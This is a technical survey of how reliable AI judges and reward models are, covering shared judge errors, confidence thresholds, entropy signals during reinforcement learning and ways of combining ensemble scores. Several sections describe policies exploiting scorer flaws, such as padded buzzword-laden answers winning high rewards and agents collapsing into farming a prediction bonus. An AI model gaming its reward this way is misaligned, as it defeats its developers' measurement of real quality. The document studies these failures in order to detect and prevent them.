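Kim and colleagues compared models that all generate text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked whether judges with a different design would make different mistakes. Decision models return a probability for each permitted grade and write no reasoning. In September and October 2026, they compared two of these models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with low-priced language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges graded the same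 responses on the same criteria, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded responses and checked how the three language-model judges had graded them. The judges gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong grade to other responses with the same criterion and human label. This baseline is stricter than random picking because it accounts for any shared tendency among the judges to grade more harshly than people. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

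Many of these errors may be reasonable grades. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The judges may also have learned from related data. The Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and a model closely related to the OpenAI judge labeled part of its training data. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data.

The judges complemented each other poorly. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a two-stage system that accepts a decision model's confident verdicts and sends the remaining cases to one of the low-priced language-model judges. It beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. The system's main benefit was lower cost.

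### Why judges agree more with one another than with people

On all seven sets of graded responses, the judges in that study agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels. Shared errors among the judges, noisy human ratings, or both can produce this pattern.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, each judge adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25, and each human rater adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Two judges' scores then have a correlation of 1/1.25 = 0.8, and two people's ratings a correlation of 1/2 = 0.5. The correlation between a judge and a person is 1/√(1.25 × 2) = 0.63. The judges agree more with one another than with people, although they share no error at all. Under these assumptions,

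judge–human correlation = √(judge–judge correlation × human–human correlation)

A clearly lower figure suggests that the judges consistently reward something that people don't, or the reverse. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all three correlations for five judges and three human raters, who scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The "expected" column below applies the formula to the paper's averages.

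| Criterion | Judge–judge | Human–human | Expected judge–human | Observed judge–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Noise in the human ratings can't explain the shortfall on the first two criteria. The judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they were partly judging something different. The shortfall was smaller for task quality, the only criterion with requirements that a grader could verify. So agreement among judges is better evidence of quality when the question has a checkable answer.

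The choice of human reference can hide such a gap. Averaging several people's ratings reduces noise, so a judge correlates better with the average than with one person. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging alone raised the judges' correlation on task quality from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between individual people. A fair comparison scores a judge and a held-out person against the same remaining raters. A similar comparison makes the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's data look better. On four of the six sets with several raters, the judges matched the human label at least as well as one rater matched the others. On the essays they did far worse, at 0.18 against 0.50.

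Comparing a judge with human raters only on items the raters disagreed about is also misleading, because selecting those items lowers measured human agreement by construction, and a judge that played no part in the selection looks better by comparison. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed human ratings of code summaries, commit messages and code readability. On the code summaries, they put a held-out human rater in the judge's place, and that person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. Over all items, the best judges from the original studies did worse than a held-out person, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

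### Alarms that need no answer key

All of these checks use human labels, but a developer without any can still prove that some panels contain a bad judge. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a method that goes through every possible answer key and tests whether all the judges could meet a required accuracy under it. If no key allows this, at least one judge is less accurate than required.

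Suppose two judges mark the same 10 answers as pass or fail, and the developer requires each to be at least 80% accurate. Judge 1 passes 9 answers and Judge 2 passes 2. If G of the answers are good, Judge 1 has made at least |9 − G| errors and Judge 2 at least |G − 2|. These add up to at least 7, whatever G is. Two judges that met the requirement would make at most 4 errors between them, so at least one judge falls short and the alarm goes off.

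Comparing only the number of answers each judge passes can hide disagreements about individual answers. If two judges each pass five of 10 answers but never the same one, their totals match even though they disagree on every answer. One of them must be wrong each time, so they make 10 errors between them.

The alarm gives no false positives as long as every item has a right answer. However, it can't identify the bad judge or distinguish a bad judge from a badly posed question. It also misses most failures of the kind Kohli measured. With pass-or-fail verdicts, each disagreement means exactly one error, so an alarm set at 80% accuracy goes off only if two judges disagree on more than 40% of the answers. At Kohli's average error correlation of 0.39, two equally accurate judges would be expected to disagree on at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.39), or about 30%, even if each were right only half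 the time. The alarm normally wouldn't go off, and it never could if the judges made all their mistakes on the same answers.

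## What does entropy reveal about a scorer?

A judge that gives an answer 4 out of 5 may have put 95% of its probability on that grade, or only 40%. The grade is the same in both cases, but verdict entropy is higher in the second. High verdict entropy suggests that the verdict is unreliable, whereas for policy entropy the worrying sign is usually a fall.

### Two formulas

If a judge gives grade g the probability q(g), its verdict entropy is

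H(q) = −Σ q(g) log q(g)

The sum runs over the grades. The entropy is zero when the judge puts all its probability on one grade, and with five grades it cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats. For policy entropy, the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the formula then takes the average over the T positions in a response:

H(π) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | sₜ) log π(v | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the prompt plus all tokens before position t. A value of 0.69 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every position.

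Entropy does not depend on the order of the grades. Suppose one judge splits its probability evenly between grades 1 and 5, and another splits it evenly between 3 and 4. Both have an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, but the variances of their grades are 4 and 0.25. The second judge is uncertain only between adjacent grades, while the first is uncertain whether the response is terrible or excellent. The first judge's average grade is 3, a grade to which it assigns no probability. A developer who uses average grades as rewards should therefore look at the variance as well as the entropy. When a judge only chooses between two responses, order doesn't matter, and both measures show how close its probabilities are to 50%.

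### Accepting a verdict or passing it on

The simplest way to use a judge's confidence is to set a threshold. The developer accepts verdicts to which the judge gives a probability of, say, at least 90%, and sends the rest to a stronger judge or a person. With two options, this is the same as accepting verdicts with an entropy below about 0.33 nats.

Judges tend to be overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared judges' confidence with how often they agreed with the majority of human annotators. The judges were of the GPT-4 generation, so the figures are dated. On AlpacaEval, a set of chat responses, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72% of the time, and its probabilities were off by an average of 22 percentage points. Those probabilities separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of 0.64. When the judge was asked to state its confidence as a number, the AUROC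 was 0.55, close to chance. Sampling several chains of reasoning and computing the entropy of their conclusions took more compute and did about as well as the simpler methods.

Jung and colleagues got better estimates by simulating a group of annotators. They prompted the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. The average error fell to 10 points and the AUROC rose to 0.72. The averaged probability is close to 50% when the simulated annotators disagree, so it reflects some of the uncertainty that doesn't show up with a single prompt.

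Their method then chooses the threshold from human labels.

1. Collect human preferences on a few hundred pairs (500 in the main experiments), and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge contradicts the human majority on pairs above it.
3. Use the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ.
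4. Lower the threshold and repeat until the bound exceeds the tolerated rate α. Keep the last threshold that passed.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge then agrees with the human majority on at least a share 1 − α of the verdicts it accepts. Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and 200 of the labelled pairs lie above some threshold. If the judge disagrees with the human majority on 12 of them, the upper bound on its disagreement rate is 8.8%, which is below α, so the threshold passes. If it disagrees on 15, the observed rate is 7.5%, but the bound is 10.5% and the threshold fails.

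Jung and colleagues applied this to a cascade that starts with a small judge, passes uncertain pairs to a larger one, and gives no verdict if the largest is also uncertain. They repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. They targeted 90% agreement on summaries and 85% on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

| Method | Summaries: pairs judged | Summaries: runs that met the target | Chatbot Arena: pairs judged | Chatbot Arena: runs that met the target |
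|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, confidence at or above the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold based on the observed rate missed the target in about half of the runs. A threshold based on the upper bound met it in just over 90% of runs, as the choice of δ guarantees, and left roughly the same share of pairs without a verdict.

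The guarantee covers average agreement with people across accepted verdicts, not the reliability of each verdict or its correctness. It also assumes that new pairs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and testing on responses from others, and agreement still met the target in more than 90% of runs. A policy in training is a harder case because the judge may confidently overrate the policy's new responses, so this threshold too would need fresh labels as training proceeds.

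Some of the pairs that a judge declines have no clear answer for human annotators either. In Chatbot Arena, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs that the cascade judged, compared with 82% on pairs that it declined. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) treats this as a general problem with verdict entropy, which adds together aleatoric uncertainty (the experts disagree) and epistemic uncertainty (the judge can't predict what they would choose). An expert's label helps much more with epistemic uncertainty.

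The study separates them with a small regression, fitted to existing labels, that estimates how far the judge's prediction on each item can be trusted. The method worked in a test with dice whose true bias was known. On ChaosNLI, a data set with many human labels per item, choosing items by epistemic uncertainty used a labelling budget better than choosing them by total uncertainty, but no better than a simple rule based on label counts.

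### Entropy across a panel

With several judges, a developer can compute entropy from their votes or from their average probability. If five judges each give response A a 55% chance of being better, all five vote for A and the vote entropy is zero. But the entropy of the average probability is 0.69, almost the maximum, because none of the judges was sure.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested how well each version ranks a panel's wrong verdicts above its right ones. They also proposed a risk score, SCUR, which needs no human labels and combines three signals:

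- the entropy of the panel's average preference, as estimated by a statistical model of the judges
- how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' responses would predict
- how much the preference changes when the prompt changes, for instance when the two responses swap places

The last three columns of the table give the AUROC. The third signal was available for Chatbot Arena, LLMBar and LLMEval².

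| Test set | Panel's error rate | Vote entropy | Entropy of average probability | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

Entropy did best on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions with definite answers. Accepting only the lowest-entropy half of the verdicts there cut the error rate from 23.0% to 7.9%, and SCUR cut it to 6.2%. On Chatbot Arena, the error rate fell only from 34.3% to 22.9% with entropy and 19.5% with SCUR. The last two sets had just 83 and 40 test items, so their figures are rough. These AUROCs are in the same range as the 0.65 to 0.71 that Formenti and colleagues found for an ensemble of preference models.

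Entropy cannot flag an error on which all the judges are confident. Ba and colleagues therefore looked separately at items where at least 80% of the judges voted the same way, and SCUR had the highest average AUROC on all five sets. In one Chatbot Arena case, all the judges chose the wrong response, but their preference was among the most sensitive in the set to response order. A shared error that persists under a new order and a new rubric would still receive a low risk score, and Ba and colleagues warn against treating a low score as a guarantee.

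### Why reinforcement learning lowers policy entropy

During training, policy entropy often falls so far that researchers speak of entropy collapse. It happens even when the scorer makes no mistakes:

1. Each update makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more probable.
2. A competent policy already gives high probability to tokens that tend to lead to good answers, so the update mostly raises probabilities that were high to begin with.
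3. The next batch of responses comes from this narrower distribution. Rare alternatives appear less often and have fewer chances to earn a reward.

A simplified update shows when this happens. Let A be the advantage of a token, meaning how much better than expected the result is when the policy chooses it. If the update multiplies each probability by exp(ηA), for a small step size η, and rescales them to add up to 1, then

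change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

Entropy falls when the more likely tokens have higher advantages. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, and an exact checker scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. With η = 1, two updates raise the share of right answers to 80% and then 92%. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.50 and then 0.29. If the policy starts with only 20% right answers, the first update raises entropy from 0.50 to 0.67, because probability moves towards the right answer, which was less likely. Entropy starts to fall once the right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one.

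*ENVS* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate computer interfaces, cites earlier measurements in which this covariance stayed positive throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two related algorithms. It adds that such training cannot raise entropy again without an explicit entropy bonus.

Entropy can change even when the scorer stays the same, so that last claim is too strong. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised entropy by changing only how the training algorithm, GRPO, limits its updates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. By default, GRPO gives no further incentive to raise a token's probability once it is 20% above its value at the start of the round. A token at 80% can therefore rise to 96%, but a token at 1% only to 1.2%. When they raised the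 limit to 28%, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing.

They found that other factors unrelated to the scorer's accuracy also affect entropy. Making more updates per batch of responses made entropy fall faster under the default limit and rise faster under the looser one. Less varied training problems generally led to lower entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the choice of algorithm and the number format also matter, since entropy developed differently with two 16-bit formats. Two runs with the same scorer can therefore have quite different entropy curves.

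Low entropy is also a poor guide to performance. Jin and colleagues measured rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The correlations ranged from −0.89 for coding to 0.63 for following instructions, and most were weak. In a separate run, an adjustable entropy bonus kept entropy near its initial level, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose higher than it did without the bonus. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't prove failure, and accuracy can improve without one.

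The fall in entropy makes a model's confidence less informative. After GRPO training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its right and its wrong answers, and the gap between them narrowed. The effect was stronger in runs where entropy fell further. Jin and colleagues studied answers to mathematics problems, not verdicts, but a judge trained the same way might have low verdict entropy even when it is wrong.

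### Separating collapse from healthy training

Since entropy alone is ambiguous, two studies from 2026 combine it with other measurements. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (July 2026), Wang studied Qwen 3 agents with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO to do household tasks in a text-based simulator. The agents earned a reward for finishing the task and a small bonus when they improved at predicting what they would observe next. A program checked each prediction against the actual observation, so no learned scorer was involved.

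Every run that kept this bonus under GRPO's standard settings collapsed. The agents ended up predicting with 100% accuracy but completing almost no tasks. In one of these runs, the agent mostly repeated the same action and visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 in a healthy run.

Wang traces the failure to the way GRPO standardises rewards within a group of attempts. Suppose all four attempts at a task fail and earn bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Bonuses ten times larger or smaller would give the same numbers, so even tiny bonuses determine the whole update. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, the 4-billion-parameter agent completed 52% of its tasks, about the same share as without the bonus.

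An alarm based only on low entropy would have gone off in three runs that didn't collapse:

- One agent's entropy dipped to 0.095 while it was succeeding at its tasks.
- Another's dipped to 0.094 early in training, while its prediction accuracy was falling. This agent finished below the baseline but never collapsed.
- A third's reached 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

An 8-billion-parameter agent that did collapse had an entropy of 0.03, barely different from the third case. In collapsed runs with the bonus, entropy later climbed back to between 0.39 and 0.52 while the success rate stayed at zero.

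Wang's combined rule raises an alarm only after entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episode length has reached 95% of the maximum. The agent is by then predictable and very good at earning the bonus, but no longer finishes its tasks early. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and tested the rule on 14 others. It detected all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps before the success rate dropped to near zero for good. It also raised one alarm among the 11 healthy runs, for an agent that later turned out to be somewhat below the baseline.

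Three detections out of three are weak evidence, since a rule that catches only 37% of collapses would catch all three 5% of the time. Two of the 11 healthy runs had also helped inspire the rule. The rule doesn't cover every kind of collapse. Two 8-billion-parameter agents that learned prediction through a separate training loss, rather than through the reward, collapsed without their episodes stretching to the maximum length. The condition on prediction accuracy is also specific to this bonus, so a developer with an ordinary reward model would need a substitute.

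In *Long-MDR* (October 2026), Tai, Zhang and colleagues use entropy to decide when to undo part of a run. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer research questions with up to 75 rounds of searching and browsing. A judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored each final answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the known correct answer. The reward was this score, minus small penalties for behaviour such as repeated searches, plus a small bonus for finishing unprompted.

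The rule compares moving averages over a window of updates. It triggers when, for several checks in a row, entropy has dropped by more than a set amount while the judge's score has changed by less than a set amount. The system then restores the last checkpoint from before the drop, strengthens the entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the reported run, training resumed from step 20, entropy eventually recovered, and validation accuracy rose above that of the run without the intervention. This single rescue changed both the entropy bonus and the learning rate, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

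The rule is meant to detect a policy that has stopped exploring, which is a different problem from a scorer that has become unreliable. The table compares three ways a run can develop while entropy falls.

| Development | Policy entropy | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful training | falls | rises | rises |
| Premature convergence | falls | stalls | stalls |
| Overoptimisation | falls | rises | falls |

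The rollback rule detects premature convergence. In an overoptimised run the score keeps rising, so the rule would not trigger. Only a measure of true quality can distinguish that run from a successful one, because entropy and score cannot. The judge in this study had the correct answers, which makes it harder to fool than a judge of open-ended writing. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on runs with program-checked rewards, likewise treats entropy collapse as a separate problem from reward that rises while evaluation results fall. When reward rises and evaluation results fall, Verma recommends looking first at the parts of the reward and at the model's behaviour.

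### Entropy, disagreement and true quality together

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, come closest to measuring all three in the same runs. They argue that cautious training before reinforcement learning can make later reward hacking worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version against the average score of three small reward models and measured true quality by accuracy on GSM8K.

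In their explanation, a high β lowers policy entropy, the low-entropy policy writes responses unfamiliar to the reward models, and the reward models then disagree, which gives the policy more errors to exploit.

The theory behind the first step contradicts itself. One proposition in the paper is that entropy never rises as β increases, but its proof derives the opposite, that entropy never falls, and presents this as confirmation. The proof starts from the policy that DPO aims for, which is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the starting policy and r is DPO's implicit reward.

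The derivation also leaves π₀ out of the entropy formula, which is correct only if the starting policy gives every response the same probability. With π₀ included, the derivative is

dH/dβ = (1/β²)[Var(r)/β + Cov(r, log π₀)]

The first term is never negative, but the second can have either sign, so raising β can raise or lower entropy. The direction depends on whether the reward is higher for the response that the starting policy already makes more likely. Suppose the starting policy gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, and the reward for one of them is 1 point higher. If A has the higher reward, raising β from 0.5 to 1 raises the entropy from 0.08 to 0.17. If B does, the same change lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.54.

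The measurements do not support the first two steps either.

| | β = 0.31 | β = 1.00 | β = 2.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy after DPO | 0.81–0.82 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Distance of responses from the reward models' training data | 0.175 | between the two | 0.163 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| Reward-hacking measure | 31.1 | 43.0 | 145.8 |

Entropy was nearly the same for all three policies. During reinforcement learning it fell by 0.004 for the lowest β and rose by 0.0025 for the highest, so the most cautious policy did not narrow. As written, the paper's formula averages over prompt tokens rather than response tokens, and Jin and colleagues found that prompt entropy is only weakly related to accuracy. Responses at high β were closer to the reward models' training data. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that low diversity among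 the responses, rather than distance from the training data, caused the disagreement, but they did not test that separately.

Disagreement and the hacking measure both increased with β. But the experiment tested only three values of β, with one run each, so a quantity unrelated to β would still have a one-in-six chance of increasing at each step.

The hacking measure is also very sensitive to starting values, which makes it weak evidence that caution causes reward hacking. It divides the reward models' score and the accuracy by their values at the start of training, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. For most of the training the difference was negative, so accuracy had grown more than the score, the reverse of overoptimisation. At the lowest β the difference reached about −3 million, probably because the measured accuracy at the start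 was zero and the formula divided by a tiny constant instead.

The experiment is also a weak test of entropy as a warning signal, because entropy hardly varied. Entropy changed greatly in Wang's runs and in those of Tai and colleagues, and both studies measured task success, but neither used an ensemble of scorers. No published study appears to track entropy, ensemble disagreement and true quality through the same overoptimised run and report which changes first. A direct test could repeat the gold-scorer experiments of Gao and colleagues with several reward models and record policy entropy.

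## How can a training run discount scores that look unreliable?

An ensemble gives each response several scores, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning need a single number. The rule that combines the scores can ignore disagreement between scorers, subtract a penalty for it, give less weight to uncertain scorers, or leave the response out of training.

### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule is to average the scores. Coste and colleagues point out that this isn't cautious, because a single scorer that overrates a response raises the mean even if all the others are accurate. The median is robust to one outlier in either direction. Taking the lowest score is safe as long as at least one scorer doesn't overrate the response. A penalised mean subtracts a multiple of the scores' spread from their average. Coste and colleagues measure the spread by the variance, and Eisenstein and colleagues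 by the standard deviation.

In the earlier example, three scorers rated response A at 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 and response B at 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The table adds a response C, whose scores of −0.4, 1.7 and 1.7 mirror B's around their shared mean of 1.0.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
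| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The minimum and both penalties put A first. The median puts C first because it ignores C's one low score. The penalties treat B and C alike, although B may be exploiting a flaw in one scorer, while C may have a fault that only one scorer detected. When Bukharin and colleagues searched for responses on which two reward models disagreed, the lower score was usually the accurate one, which supports using the minimum. It is less clear whether this holds for ordinary responses.

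The rules also give a policy different incentives. If the policy learns to raise Scorer 1's score for B from 2.4 to 3.0, the mean rises by 0.2 and the median and minimum stay the same. The mean minus half the variance falls from 0.51 to 0.39, so exploiting one scorer further lowers the policy's reward. But the penalty can be too heavy. Subtracting the whole variance from the mean of B's original scores gives 0.02, which is lower than any of the three.

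Combining scores cautiously, by taking their median or minimum instead of their mean, makes the result noisier. If five scorers have independent, normally distributed errors with variance σ² on every response, the error variance is 0.20σ² for their mean, 0.29σ² for their median and 0.45σ² for their minimum. The minimum is also lower on average, but by the same amount for every response, so this doesn't change the ranking. A cautious rule can therefore improve selection only if the scorers overrate some responses more than others and the spread of scores helps identify those responses.

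A variance penalty can also serve a different purpose when the rewards measure different goals. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses one to stop a policy from making up for unsafe or badly formatted answers with high correctness scores. A wide spread among these rewards means that a response is good in one respect and bad in another, and doesn't show whether the scores are accurate.

### One formula for three rules

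Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They replace the single score with a distribution p over plausible rewards, which could simply be the ensemble's scores with equal weights. They then imagine an adversary that replaces p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, at a cost that grows with the distance between the two. The combined reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

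r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) }

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescaling. For B with β = 1, this cuts the weight of the score of 2.4 from 33% to 6%. With this Q, log(Q/p) equals −r/β − log E_p[e^(−r/β)]. Averaging it under Q and multiplying by β gives the cost of the move, and its first term cancels E_Q[r]. What remains is

r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

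When β is large, moving away from p incurs a large penalty, so the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, so the result is the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The table applies both versions to B, whose lowest score is 0.3.

| β | Full formula | Variance penalty |
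|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | −3.90 |

The variance penalty and the full formula agree while the penalty is mild. At β = 0.1, however, the variance penalty gives a reward far below any of the scores, and Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could produce such a value. The full formula also distinguishes between B and C, giving C only 0.48 at β = 1 because it puts more weight on one very low score than on two moderately low ones.

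Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the coefficient of the run's KL penalty, so the developer doesn't have to tune λ separately. They chose this for simplicity, but it can produce extreme penalties. A KL coefficient of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in PPO, would imply λ = 50, whereas λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments. Many runs now omit the KL penalty, and at β = 0 the formula reduces to the minimum.

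Variance estimates from small ensembles are also noisy. With five scorers, the standard error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score and its terms beyond the variance are even harder to estimate.

The penalty comes from assuming an adversary, so the derivation doesn't prove that uncertainty should lower a reward. A second derivation in the same paper has no adversary and averages over the unknown reward. The result, +β log E_p[e^(r/β)], raises the reward of uncertain responses and gives B 1.52 at β = 1. Assuming an adversary is reasonable in training, where optimisation favours overrated responses, but the paper has no experiments that test how well the resulting rewards work.

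### Results from 2023

Coste and colleagues were the first to test whether ensembles prevent overoptimisation in language models. They repeated the gold-scorer design of Gao and colleagues with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer, and ensembles of five reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters each. The five models in an ensemble started from the same pretrained model, used the same training data, and differed only in their random seeds. To imitate disagreement among annotators, they flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data.

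In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles achieved final gold scores up to about 30% higher than single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score eventually led to overoptimisation, but using its minimum score or penalising variance did not, even with 12,500 candidates.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Taking the minimum score or penalising variance reduced it, but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), which did not notably lower the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

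Gains in practice will probably be smaller, for two reasons. A percentage change in a reward score depends on where zero falls on the scale, so "75% higher" doesn't mean the responses were 75% better. The flipped labels were also random, so they contained no pattern for all five reward models to learn. Real annotators can make consistent mistakes, which every member of an ensemble would learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and found a smaller benefit. They measured how often a larger reward model scored a summary chosen by best-of-n above one from the initial policy. These results are for Reddit summaries, reward models with 3 billion parameters, and ensembles that average the scores of five models.

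| Scorer | Win rate | Reduction in losses compared with single models |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 32% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 14% |
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% | – |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a prompted language model as a judge. Its ratings also favoured ensembles over single models, but they showed more overoptimisation during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores did. Even the larger reward model's scores eventually fell in many runs with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, they fell only when the reward models were the smallest size, 220 million parameters.

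The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was the worst overall. The cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only with the smaller reward models on the summarisation task. Coste and colleagues also used small reward models, and found that cautious rules helped most clearly when the labels were noisy. Both studies suggest that caution is most useful when the individual scorers are poor.

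WARM (2024), short for "weight averaged reward models", merges several fine-tuned reward models into one by averaging their weights instead of their scores. For linear heads on the same frozen backbone, the two methods give the same result, because the score is linear in the weights. In a fully fine-tuned network the score isn't linear in the weights, so the merged model's score can differ from the mean of the individual scores.

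The merged model uses no more memory than a single reward model and needs only one pass per response. But it returns only one score, so there is no disagreement to monitor or penalise. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up the information in the spread to gain robustness. Weight averaging also depends on a shared pretrained model, since separately pretrained networks can store the same feature in different places. This rules out the more diverse ensembles that did best in the table, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that weight averaging has been studied only for fine-tuning ensembles.

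### Unreliable outliers in GRPO

GRPO compares each score with the average of its group, so one unreliable score can affect every response in the group. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a brief, practical tip and the policy writes four responses. The reward model gives 8 to a short, useful response and 20 to a long, repetitive one full of bold text and buzzwords.

The group's mean score is 9 and its standard deviation is about 6.6, so the long, padded response gets an advantage of (20 − 9)/6.6 = 1.66 and the useful response gets (8 − 9)/6.6 = −0.15. The update makes the padded response much more likely and the useful response slightly less likely.

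Pan and colleagues use a reward model that outputs an interval along with each score, and they convert the interval's width into a noise variance nᵢ² for response i. They subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores, which leaves an estimate s² of the real variation in quality. The corrected advantage is

Ãᵢ = s²/(s² + nᵢ²) × (rᵢ − μ)/s

The first factor estimates the fraction of a score's distance from the mean that is real rather than noise. It is close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

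Suppose the long response's score has a noise standard deviation of 10 and each of the other three has one of 1. The average noise variance is then about 26, so s² is 44 − 26 = 18. The long response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the useful response's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, so the update discourages it slightly more than before. The correction reduces the long response's advantage but still uses the ordinary mean for μ, which the long response's score has pulled up to 9. A mean that used the same reliability weights would be about 6.1, which is below the useful response's score.

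The correction also helps when all the responses in a group are about equally good. Standard GRPO exaggerates the tiny differences between their scores, as it did in the collapsed runs in Wang's study. The corrected formula keeps all the advantages close to zero, because s² is close to zero in such a group.

Pan and colleagues seem to make a mistake when they convert the interval to noise. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. They divide the full width by 1.645, which doubles the standard deviation of the noise and quadruples its variance. In the example, the average noise variance would then exceed the variance of the scores, and the whole group would have almost no effect on the policy.

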